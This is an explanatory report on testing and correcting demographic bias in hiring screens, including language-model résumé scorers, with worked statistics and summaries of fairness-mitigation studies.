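A team that compares many groups will find some gaps by chance. If it runs 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real disparity exists, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% cutoff by the number of comparisons. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It ranks the p-values, which are the probabilities of seeing gaps at least as large if no real difference exists, from smallest to largest. With m comparisons, the cutoff for the p-value in place k is 0.05 × k/m. The team finds the last p-value that is below its cutoff, then counts that comparison and all those above it as significant. Here are five invented results:

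| Place | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The Bonferroni correction leaves one significant result, and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four. Bonferroni keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, while Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results below 5%. Before a release, overlooking a real disparity is probably worse than investigating a false one, so Benjamini-Hochberg is often the better choice. Either correction works only if the team counts every comparison it ran, including those with unremarkable results.

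### Testing each position separately

The team also has to decide which decisions to put in the same test. Pooling different jobs gives a larger sample, but it can hide a disparity completely, as in this invented example:

| Position | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 90 of 100 (90%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 0.78 |
| Finance | 150 of 300 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
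| Both together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |

Group B does worse in both jobs, and both gaps are significant. The gaps disappear when the jobs are pooled because most of group B applied to the warehouse, which selects more people. Pooling can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out.

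*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling hid disparities in real hiring decisions. The paper studied pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics did in published analyses.

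Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. In an earlier study that the company paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues worked independently, under an agreement that let pymetrics remove confidential information but not veto the findings. Their data covered December 2018 to December 2022 and contained 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

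In aggregate, every group passed the four-fifths rule. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis by pymetrics had reached the same conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues then separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

| Group | Overall selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After Benjamini-Hochberg correction |
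| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Chance produces false alarms for every group, but almost no positions were flagged for Hispanic and White applicants, which suggests that most of the flags for Black applicants are real. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected figures may matter too, since a regulator could investigate any position with a significant gap.

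The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about 26% of all those with a known race, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward. After correction, the problem affected Black applicants in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions but only 2 of 64 in sales.

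Few positions showed adverse impact by gender alone, with 17 against women and one against men. When race and gender were combined, only 56 positions showed adverse impact on Black women, but half of the Black women in the data had applied to at least one of them.

The study's biggest weakness is that race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics collected it. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them undercount the harm, since they missed some affected applicants and had to skip positions where they knew the race of too few applicants. But if applicants who reported their race scored differently from those who didn't, the measured gaps could be too large or too small. Disparities were also hard to detect in positions with few applicants. With 30 applicants in each of two groups and half of them selected overall, a gap must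 reach about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant.

The researchers had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not compare true positive rates or check whether the models predicted job performance. They also did not know whom the employers hired. Adverse impact in these data does not prove that an employer broke the law, and other vendors' tools, such as résumé screeners, may behave differently. The study did not compare the models with versions that pymetrics had left uncorrected. The correction may have helped, but it left disparities that the vendor's pooled analysis did not detect.

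### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also studied people who applied to several positions that use the same vendor. If four positions each reject 41.8% of applicants, the average in these data, and decide independently, they will all reject the same person about 3% of the time (0.418⁴). But 10% of people who applied to four positions received no recommendation. Among the 522 people who applied to ten, the figure was 4%, or about 20 people. However many applications people made, the researchers found that more of them were rejected everywhere than would be if positions decided independently at their own rejection rates.

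This probably happened because pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so similar models kept evaluating the same data. More than one company used the same model in 42 cases. For comparison, the researchers analyzed a field experiment in which economists sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies that did not all use the same screening vendor. Applicants in that experiment were rejected by every company they applied to about as often as expected if the companies had decided independently.

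The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 models to find out whether every model would reject the same person. They obtained results for 939 people, and each was recommended by at least 52 models. But under more realistic assumptions about where people apply, an applicant would have to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Comparing selection rates by group cannot reveal this problem, because the people rejected everywhere may belong to any group. A vendor could look for it before release by running the same test applicants through all its models.

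### Changing only the name

Groups of real applicants may differ in their qualifications, so a gap in their outcomes is hard to interpret. A counterfactual test avoids this problem by changing only a detail that signals a protected attribute, usually the name, and checking whether the decision changes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such a test on 14 language models. They wrote pairs of profiles with the same education and work history, gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one, and asked each model whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen.

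Each model judged 24,024 pairs. Only pairs with different decisions carry information about the gap, so Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the rest. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White candidate got a yes, and c the number in which only the Black candidate did, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, b was 953 and c was 443. The statistic is 509² / 1,396, or about 186, far above the 5% cutoff of 3.84. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names, slightly larger than the 1.6 points in the field experiment at 108 companies, whose design Gao and colleagues copied.

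None of the newer models significantly favored White names or men. The table shows some of the results in percentage points, with "n.s." marking those not significant after a Bonferroni correction.

| Model | White rate minus Black rate | Men's rate minus women's rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 (n.s.) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 (n.s.) | −0.03 (n.s.) |
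| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |

The largest reversals were 3.01 points in favor of Black names (Llama 3.1 8B) and 5.80 points in favor of women (Claude 3 Haiku). Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods pushed the models past neutral and then back toward it. This is plausible, but the claim of a change between generations depends heavily on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023 in the panel.

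A name test also needs a baseline for random variation. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) tested two recruitment platforms and found that the same algorithm could score identical résumés differently on different attempts. If 6% of decisions change when the team swaps the names, but 5% change when it submits the same résumé twice, most of the changes are noise. Random changes should favor each group equally often, so the difference between b and c, the numbers of changes favoring each group, is more informative than their sum. In an example from Yashwant and colleagues, one of the borderline results was for the neutral résumés, which had no added signal of a protected attribute.

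Yashwant and colleagues use language models to write the test résumés, which makes it practical to repeat the test whenever the software changes. A model might make one version sound more qualified, so they first create a neutral résumé and then add the attribute being tested. They recommend writing the résumés with a model from a different family than the one that scores them, because a model may give higher scores to text in its own style. They also include unqualified candidates, since a biased tool might wrongly promote some people as well as reject others.

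### What changes the result for language models

Résumé tests can vary cues other than names and examine outputs other than interview decisions. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They varied names, pronouns and affiliations, and added descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for each version, first in the role of an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior one.

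All five models gave men higher average salaries in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The different descriptions caused much of this gap. When both versions had the same description, the man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior recruiter. Male-style descriptions raised the estimate in every case. A team that changes the name and the wording together cannot tell which one affected the estimate.

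These results don't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that newer models mostly favor women. The two studies used different cues, and a model could favor a woman for an interview while suggesting lower pay for her. An employer that uses software for both interview and pay decisions should test both.

The team should also check that the model can identify the group each test input is meant to signal. If it can't, finding no gap for that group means little. In a sample of Keita and colleagues' résumés, four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost perfectly, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time and the White ones 8%, mostly because they answered that the group was unclear.

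Test results for the same model and résumés can change with the rest of the prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, the study that added college affiliations to résumés, also tested instructions not to discriminate. In a simple setting, these kept racial gaps close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by 6 to 9 percentage points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the smaller Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

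Asking the three larger models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. All the gaps favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused them, but removing that language made little difference.

A reviewer who read the models' explanations would not have noticed the disparity. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either one. A team therefore has to compare decisions, using the exact model, prompt, company text and cutoff that it plans to release. The results of a vendor's general test may not hold for a client that adds its own text, and a team that edits the prompt should test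 again. The models in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2026, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

### What counterfactual tests miss

Software can pass a name test perfectly and still disadvantage a group. Changing Emily to Ryan on a résumé leaves any employment gap unchanged, so a name test cannot measure the effect of such proxies for gender.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to measure several routes at once. They used US population statistics to create 60,884 résumés for five occupations, so that education, experience, names and locations differed between groups roughly as they do among real workers. Language models scored the résumés from 0 to 100. The researchers then divided the effect of gender or race on the score into parts:

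total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies.

Yu and colleagues counted education and years of experience as qualifications, and names and addresses as proxies. If men gain 4 points directly but women gain 4 through better education, the two effects cancel and the average scores are equal. They found this kind of canceling in 6 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute. In another 6, the gap came only through qualifications, which an employer might be able to defend. In 53, both qualifications and proxies contributed to the gap.

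The direct effect was significant in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the résumé did not state the attribute or include a photo. The effect must therefore have come from something else in the résumé, perhaps names, which vary more than the broad categories used in such an analysis. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

The division depends on what the team accepts as a qualification. Years of experience may look legitimate, but past discrimination or childcare can reduce them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the variables could be sorted differently. The method also requires knowing everyone's attributes and making assumptions about which variables cause which, so a team would need a statistician to use it.

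Counterfactual tests can also examine individual decisions. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, replaces a person's protected attributes and close proxies with those of the advantaged group and scores the person again. The shift is

Δ = original score − new score.

A rejected applicant who would have passed with the new score goes on a list for human review. Whether a shift in score changes the outcome depends on both its size and the applicant's distance from the cutoff, so a small shift near the cutoff can matter more than a large one far below it.

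Barach tested the method on census income records, treating a high income as the favorable decision. People counted as harmed if the same substitution changed the decision about them. Reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of these people, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group membership. This shows that the method can direct reviewers efficiently to such cases, but not that it finds all the discrimination. Correcting the flagged decisions did not raise the impact ratio to 0.8, because variables that Barach had treated as merit, such as education and working hours, still carried information about the groups. The test would also miss proxies that nobody had listed.

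A name test is useful for finding unequal treatment of equally qualified people, but comparing real applicants is better for finding unequal outcomes. A team needs to do both, and to compare true positive rates between groups if it has labels it trusts.

### Recording the results

The team can put its results in a model card, a short document that accompanies a model and explains what it is for and how well it works for different groups. For the invented hiring screen, the card might contain these entries:

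| Entry | What the team writes |
| --- | --- |
| Intended use | Choosing applicants to interview for one office job |
| Version | Model, prompt, cutoff and date of the test |
| Test data | 1,000 past applicants whose records the team kept out of training |
| Selection rates | A 50%, B 35%; impact ratio 0.70; z = 4.7 |
| True positive rates | A 80%, B 65%; z = 3.7 |
| Comparisons | Two planned and two run; both significant after correction |
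| Groups too small to judge | Applicants over 60; women in group B |
| Name test | Not yet done |
| Decision | Do not release |

The card should include the empty name test, because a deployer could otherwise assume that the screen had passed it. The card should also give the screen's version, because a later change to the cutoff or prompt would make the results outdated. Yashwant and colleagues describe model cards as a complement to testing, not a substitute, and a deployer would learn little about bias from a card with no results by group. This screen failed by a wide margin, so the team must correct or abandon it.

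## Correcting a disparity in the model

The invented hiring screen rejected 63 of group B's 180 qualified applicants, so its true positive rate was 0.65 for group B, compared with 0.80 for group A. A team that wants to keep such a screen can change the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. Widely used methods for these are, in order, reweighting, adversarial training and group-specific cutoffs.

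### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting makes some training records count more than others without changing any of them. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, examine the standard version, in which a record's weight depends on its group and its label:

weight = (share of records from the group × share of records with the label) / share of records with both.

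The numerator is the share that would have both the group and the label if the two were unrelated. Suppose the screen's training data has the same makeup as its 1,000 applicants, 510 of whom are qualified. The weight for qualified members of group A is then 0.60 × 0.51 / 0.33 = 0.93.

| | Actual records | Records if group and label were unrelated | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A, qualified | 330 | 306 | 0.93 |
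| Group A, unqualified | 270 | 294 | 1.09 |
| Group B, qualified | 180 | 204 | 1.13 |
| Group B, unqualified | 220 | 196 | 0.89 |

After weighting, 51% of each group counts as qualified. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) explains that the training procedure applies the weights when it computes the loss, the measure of error it tries to minimize. Missing a qualified member of group B now adds more to the loss than missing one from group A.

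The effect is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum to a probability. If group membership is one of the inputs, Ionescu and colleagues show that reweighting moves everyone in a group by the same amount:

shift = logit(qualified share overall) − logit(qualified share in the group), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

In the hiring example, the shift is −0.16 for group A and +0.24 for group B. With a cutoff of 0.5, an applicant from group A now needs an original probability of 0.54 to pass, and one from group B needs 0.44. Reweighting therefore works much like giving the groups different cutoffs without anyone setting them.

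Group B's share moves further because group B is smaller, which puts the overall share closer to group A's. This helps a small group with a low recorded qualification rate but can hurt one with a high rate. Ionescu and colleagues simulated a medical prediction task 3,000 times, each time with accurate labels and 10,000 people. In one version, 13.5% of a minority group had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighting lowered the minority's predicted risk, and the model went from missing 30.7% of the minority's cases to missing 36.8%, or 82 more per 10,000 minority members.

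The gap between the groups in missed cases still shrank, from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. About three-quarters of that improvement came from serving the minority worse. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a team that checked only accuracy and the size of the gap would have considered the correction a success.

When the minority had the lower rate instead, reweighting cut its missed cases by 11.2 points and raised the majority's by 2.0. Ionescu and colleagues recommend the method when the groups should have equal selection rates and there is evidence that bias has favored one group at the other's expense. Past hiring decisions may well fit that description.

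### Training against an adversary

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models at once. The predictor estimates whether an applicant is qualified, and the adversary tries to guess the applicant's group from that estimate. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The predictor makes its estimates.
2. The adversary guesses each person's group from them.
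3. The training procedure adjusts the adversary to guess better.
4. It adjusts the predictor to estimate qualification better while making the adversary's task harder.

If the adversary does no better than chance, the estimates carry no usable information about the group. The team chooses the fairness measure by choosing the adversary's inputs. Giving it only the estimates pushes the predictor toward equal selection rates, while adding the true labels pushes the predictor toward equal true and false positive rates.

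In the last step, the predictor's internal weights move in the direction opposite to

g(P) − [projection of g(P) onto g(A)] − α × g(A),

where g(P) and g(A) are the gradients of the predictor's and the adversary's errors, meaning the directions in which those errors grow fastest. The middle term removes any part of the update that would affect the adversary, so the predictor cannot help it by accident. The last term makes the adversary worse, and α controls how strongly.

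In a small artificial example, ordinary training gave group membership a weight of +0.7. Adversarial training gave it a weight of −0.6, which canceled the information about the group in the other input, a proxy for group membership. Deleting the group column would have left that information in place.

Zhang and colleagues then predicted high incomes in census records:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
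| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| False positive rate | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for women and men became nearly equal. But the model correctly identified only 2 more of the 590 high-earning women and 222 fewer of the 3,256 high-earning men. A hiring screen with the same results would have done almost nothing for qualified women.

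The method is also hard to run. Zhang and colleagues wanted equal error rates, but at first the training often settled on a model closer to equal selection rates, so they had to increase α gradually. They warn that poor settings can quickly make training fail. Their proof that the method works relies on assumptions that most neural networks do not meet.

### Adjusting the outputs

A team can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the cutoff for each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes how. The team takes records with reliable labels, calculates each group's true positive rate at every possible cutoff, and picks a pair of cutoffs at which the rates match. If several pairs work, it picks the one with the lowest expected loss from errors.

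To reach a true positive rate of 0.80, the invented screen must select 144 of group B's 180 qualified applicants, 27 more than it does now. Lowering group B's cutoff admits the applicants who scored just below it, and some of them will be unqualified. How many depends on how well the model ranks people in group B. The table shows the results if three-quarters, half or a third of the added applicants are qualified. Group A's results stay the same.

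| Qualified share of those added | People added | Unqualified among them | Group B's selection rate | Group B's false positive rate | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 81.2% |
| Three-quarters | 36 | 9 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 83.0% |
| Half | 54 | 27 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 81.2% |
| A third | 81 | 54 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 78.5% |

The equal opportunity difference is zero in all three cases. In the best case, the old cutoff was too high for group B, and lowering it makes the screen more accurate. In the worst, the employer interviews two unqualified people for every qualified one it gains.

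Matching false positive rates as well is harder, because a single cutoff per group usually can't match both rates. Hardt and colleagues solve this with two cutoffs and a lottery for people who score between them. A job applicant might reasonably object to being refused an interview at random.

They estimated what each rule would cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 for people from four racial and ethnic groups. They assumed that lending was profitable when at least 82% of borrowers with a given score would repay.

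| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
| --- | --- |
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Same true positive rate | 92.8% |
| Same true and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Same selection rate | 69.8% |

With one cutoff for everyone, Black borrowers who would have repaid were much less likely to get a loan than white borrowers who would have repaid. Matching true positive rates removed that gap but cost the lender about 7% of its profit. Hardt and colleagues think the lender should bear this cost because the lender can reduce it by building a more accurate model, whereas borrowers can do nothing about the model's mistakes.

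This method doesn't need access to the training data, so a deployer can use it on a purchased system that reports scores. But it requires knowing each applicant's group at the time of the decision, and the team first has to check whether the law allows different cutoffs by race or sex.

### Who gains and who loses

Most comparisons of mitigation methods report the size of the gap and the overall accuracy, which don't show which group's results changed. *Software Fairness Dilemma*, the 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues defined the common disparity measures, also examined each group separately. They applied eight methods, including the three above, to 44 tasks built from five public datasets and four types of model. They corrected for one protected attribute in 32 tasks and for two in the other 12. They ran each combination 20 times with different random splits of the data.

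Gains for disadvantaged groups usually came with losses for advantaged ones. Across the eight methods and the 32 tasks with one attribute, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% of cases and fell in 3%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. The average changes for the three methods described above were these:

| Method | Selection rate, advantaged | Selection rate, disadvantaged | True positive rate, advantaged | True positive rate, disadvantaged |
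| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reweighting | −0.043 | +0.036 | −0.058 | +0.055 |
| Adversarial training | −0.026 | +0.006 | −0.049 | +0.043 |
| Adjusting outputs | −0.024 | +0.044 | −0.043 | +0.025 |

Chen and colleagues also counted how often each method had a large effect, meaning that a run with the correction would have a higher rate (or lower, for a fall) than a run without it at least 71% of the time, even if the rates differed by only a few points. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose this consistently in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and its true positive rate in 21.9% to 87.5%. The advantaged group's selection rate fell this consistently in 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks, and its true positive rate in 25.0% to 62.5%.

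They call this pattern zero-sum, although the gains and losses need not be equal. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate also rose in 61% of cases, so some of the gains went to unqualified people.

To see whether the losses were avoidable, Chen and colleagues applied MirrorFair, the method they considered the best available, only to the disadvantaged group. MirrorFair trains one model on the original records and another on a modified copy, then combines their predictions. Compared with applying it to everyone, this raised the advantaged group's selection rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and lowered it in one. The disadvantaged group did equally well in 31 tasks, and accuracy was about the same in 28. Because the advantaged group kept more of its lead, the gap in selection rates was wider in 16 tasks; it was narrower in one.

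This works only if the organization can select more people. Overall selection rates rose by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.023 when the method covered everyone. For 1,000 applicants, that means 33 extra interviews instead of 23. An employer with a fixed number of interviews can't avoid the trade-off, since every additional place for group B has to come from group A.

### Closing a gap by making everyone worse off

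Earlier studies of image and text models found a worse pattern, known as leveling down. According to Chen and colleagues, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) found that corrections made image classifiers less accurate for every group, and that the gap closed because the advantaged group lost the most. A 2023 study of image and text models by Maheshwari and colleagues found that corrections for several attributes harmed the best-served group without helping the worst-served one.

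The type of model may explain the difference. Large image models can fit their training data almost perfectly, so a correction may appear to work in training and then fail on new cases. In Chen and colleagues' study, the corrected models still made errors on 9% of their training records, and the changes for each group were similar in training and testing. But leveling down can also happen with tabular data. In Zhang and colleagues' study of census records, the gap in true positive rates closed almost entirely because men did worse.

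*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces the problem to developers instructing the software to make the groups equal and otherwise maximize accuracy. Leveling down is often the most accurate way to make them equal. To see why, suppose a deployer of the invented screen receives only yes-or-no decisions, with no scores, so it can change them only at random within each group. The deployer wants both groups to have the same true and false positive rates with the least loss of accuracy.

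The best solution is to reject about 56 of the 300 people selected from group A, including 49 who are qualified, and accept about one more person from group B. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.65, but accuracy falls from 81.2% to 76.9% and group B is no better off. Raising group B's true positive rate to 0.80 would require accepting about 111 of its rejected applicants at random, of whom only 27 would be qualified. A team can rule out the first solution by setting a minimum true positive rate for each group as well as a maximum gap between the groups.

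### The cost in accuracy

Ordinary training already optimizes for accuracy, so any additional requirement tends to reduce it. The loss is often small. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 methods on five datasets and found an average accuracy loss of 2.1% when correcting for one attribute and 2.4% for two. Reweighting reduced accuracy by 0.2% in both cases. The average loss in F1 score, which is more sensitive to mistakes about the rarer outcome, rose from 0.8% for one attribute to 1.7% for two.

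A small loss in performance may still not be worthwhile, since a model can become more equal just by ignoring qualifications, as the lottery version of the invented screen did. The 2023 study by Chen and colleagues built a baseline on this idea, gradually replacing a model's predictions with the most common outcome. When correcting for two attributes, the 11 methods beat the baseline in 52% of cases on average, with a range from 9% to 81%. In 18% of cases, they made both the disparity and the performance worse.

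However, lower measured accuracy does not always mean a worse model. If lenders wrongly turned down Black applicants in the past, the decisions of a model that approves more of them will differ from the recorded ones, and each difference will count as an error in testing.

### When correcting for one attribute worsens another

Suppose a screen evaluates 100 people in each of four groups. A correction for sex changes the decisions it is least sure about, which tend to concern people with one advantage and one disadvantage:

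| | Selected before | Selected after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 50 | 50 |
| Non-white men | 40 | 20 |
| White women | 30 | 50 |
| Non-white women | 20 | 20 |

The selection rate for men has fallen from 45% to 35%, and the rate for women has risen from 25% to 35%. The gap between white and non-white applicants has grown from 10 to 30 percentage points, and the rate for non-white women has not risen.

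This is an extreme case, but the problem is common. In the 2023 study, correcting for one attribute increased the disparity for the other in 57.5% of cases on average. The worst method, which did so in 88.3% of cases, creates artificial records to balance the data for one attribute, which can unbalance it for another. Reweighting increased the other disparity in 49.2% of cases, but the effect was rarely large. Adversarial training increased it in 64.2% of cases, often with a large effect, and adjusting the outputs increased it in 22.5%.

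Teams should correct for all the relevant attributes together. Correcting for one at a time is less reliable, because the second correction can undo the first. When Chen and colleagues corrected for attributes together, reweighting reduced the largest gap between any two subgroups in 90% of cases, adjusting the outputs in 85%, and adversarial training in only 37%.

### What the benchmarks can show

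Nearly all these results come from the same few public datasets. The smallest in the 2025 study, a German credit dataset, covers 1,000 people, and each run tested the model on 300 of them. If 70 of those 300 were creditworthy members of the smaller group, a true positive rate of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.11, twice the average change that reweighting produced in the study. Running the test 20 times reduces the effect of chance in any one split, but every run draws on the same 1,000 people.

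The 44 tasks are also less varied than they sound, because many differ only in the type of model. None of the five datasets contains hiring decisions. One is used to predict high health care use as a measure of need, which resembles the target error that Obermeyer and colleagues found in hospital software. For another, the 2023 study lists defaulting on a payment as the favorable outcome. A method that ranks first on these datasets could therefore do poorly on an employer's records.

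### Correcting a language model

An employer that screens résumés with a language model can change the instructions in the prompt, train the model further, or edit the model's internal representations. The employer usually can't reweight the model's training data, and a model that answers yes or no has no score to adjust.

Telling the model to avoid bias is the easiest correction to try but the least dependable. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of principles for fair hiring. In the tests described earlier, these worked until the prompt included details about a real company. Interview rates then differed between demographic groups by up to 15 percentage points for some combinations of model, company and instruction. *Quantifying Gender Bias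 in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two small changes to the prompt, and neither worked. Most models in that study rated women as more qualified than men but recommended lower pay for them, so an instruction that fixed the ratings could still leave the pay gap.

Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes as it processes each word. They did this in four steps:

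1. They ran the model on artificial descriptions of people of different races or genders, and averaged the activations for each group at every layer of the model.
2. They subtracted one average from the other to find a direction that separates the groups.
3. They found the midpoint between the groups along that direction.
4. While the model read real résumés, they moved every activation to that midpoint.

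If v is an activation, u the direction (with length 1) and b the midpoint, the edited activation is

v − (v · u − b) × u.

Suppose the average activations for White and Black applicants lie at 4 and 2 along the direction, so the midpoint is 3. An activation at 4.5 moves to 3 along that direction, and the rest of the activation stays the same.

In the settings where instructions had failed, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. It changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points in settings that had shown no bias. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B but 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A simpler edit, which set the activations along the direction to zero, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

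The edit requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it to open models but not to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. An employer that rents a commercial model would have to rely on the vendor. They compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, mostly without detailed job descriptions. They also cite earlier work in which Nguyen and Tan tried to erase racial bias from two smaller models. That method removed about half of the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

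Editing can affect legitimate judgments too. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that moving activations along a direction associated with expertise changed hiring rates. The Gemma models' decisions depended on candidates' expertise, while the Llama models' decisions depended on other attributes. A team should therefore check that an edited model still prefers qualified candidates, and repeat the check if it switches to another model.

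There is less evidence on further training. A developer can, for example, train the model on pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and have the same correct answer. This may last better than an instruction, but it requires suitable data, computing power and access to the model. No recent study seems to compare it with the other two approaches on hiring decisions.

The closest comparison concerns stereotypes. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four bias-mitigation methods on ten small models. They gave each model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and measured whether it assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped continuation than to one that contradicted the stereotype. One method, BiasEdit, is a form of further training that changes only a small part of the model.

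| Method | Runs that reduced the targeted stereotypes, out of 40 |
| --- | --- |
| Instructions in the prompt | 18 |
| Editing activations in one layer | 14 |
| Editing activations in the last five layers | 17 |
| Changing the model with BiasEdit | 29 |

BiasEdit had an advantage because Chand and colleagues trained it on examples from the same benchmark. They also counted any drop in stereotyped choices as a success, even if a model went past neutral. On a score that combines neutrality with coherent language, the methods significantly improved the targeted type of bias in only 20.6% of cases. The methods made other types worse in 31.5%, for instance when a correction for race worsened religious bias.

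Editing activations worked much less well for Chand and colleagues than for Karvonen and Marks. Chand and colleagues used smaller models, and their edits removed the component along the direction instead of moving it to a midpoint. They also derived the directions from short phrases and measured stereotypes rather than decisions. It is hard to tell which difference mattered most. After any correction, an employer should repeat its tests and include attributes that the correction did not target.

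### Choosing a method, or none

The choice of method should start with the cause of the disparity. All three methods for ordinary models treat the labels as correct when they equalize error rates, so they cannot fix rates distorted by biased labels. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that managers wrongly recorded 40 qualified members of group B as unqualified. The team lowers the cutoff until group B's recorded true positive rate reaches 0.80, which is 144 of 180. If the screen still rejects those 40 people, the real rate is 144 of 220, or 0.65. The team should re-examine the labels, because its report would show no gap when a gap of 0.15 remained.

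If the labels are sound and the model ranks people well within each group, changing the cutoffs is probably the best first choice because it is easy to explain and reverse. If the team controls the training data but cannot use group membership when it makes decisions, it can try reweighting, as long as it checks each group's error rates afterward. Adversarial training is harder to justify for a hiring screen based on ordinary records because it is difficult to run and handled two attributes poorly. Deployers that can only adjust a purchased product should expect less, since the corrections that McConvey and colleagues tested on a simulated college system did not consistently reduce disparities.

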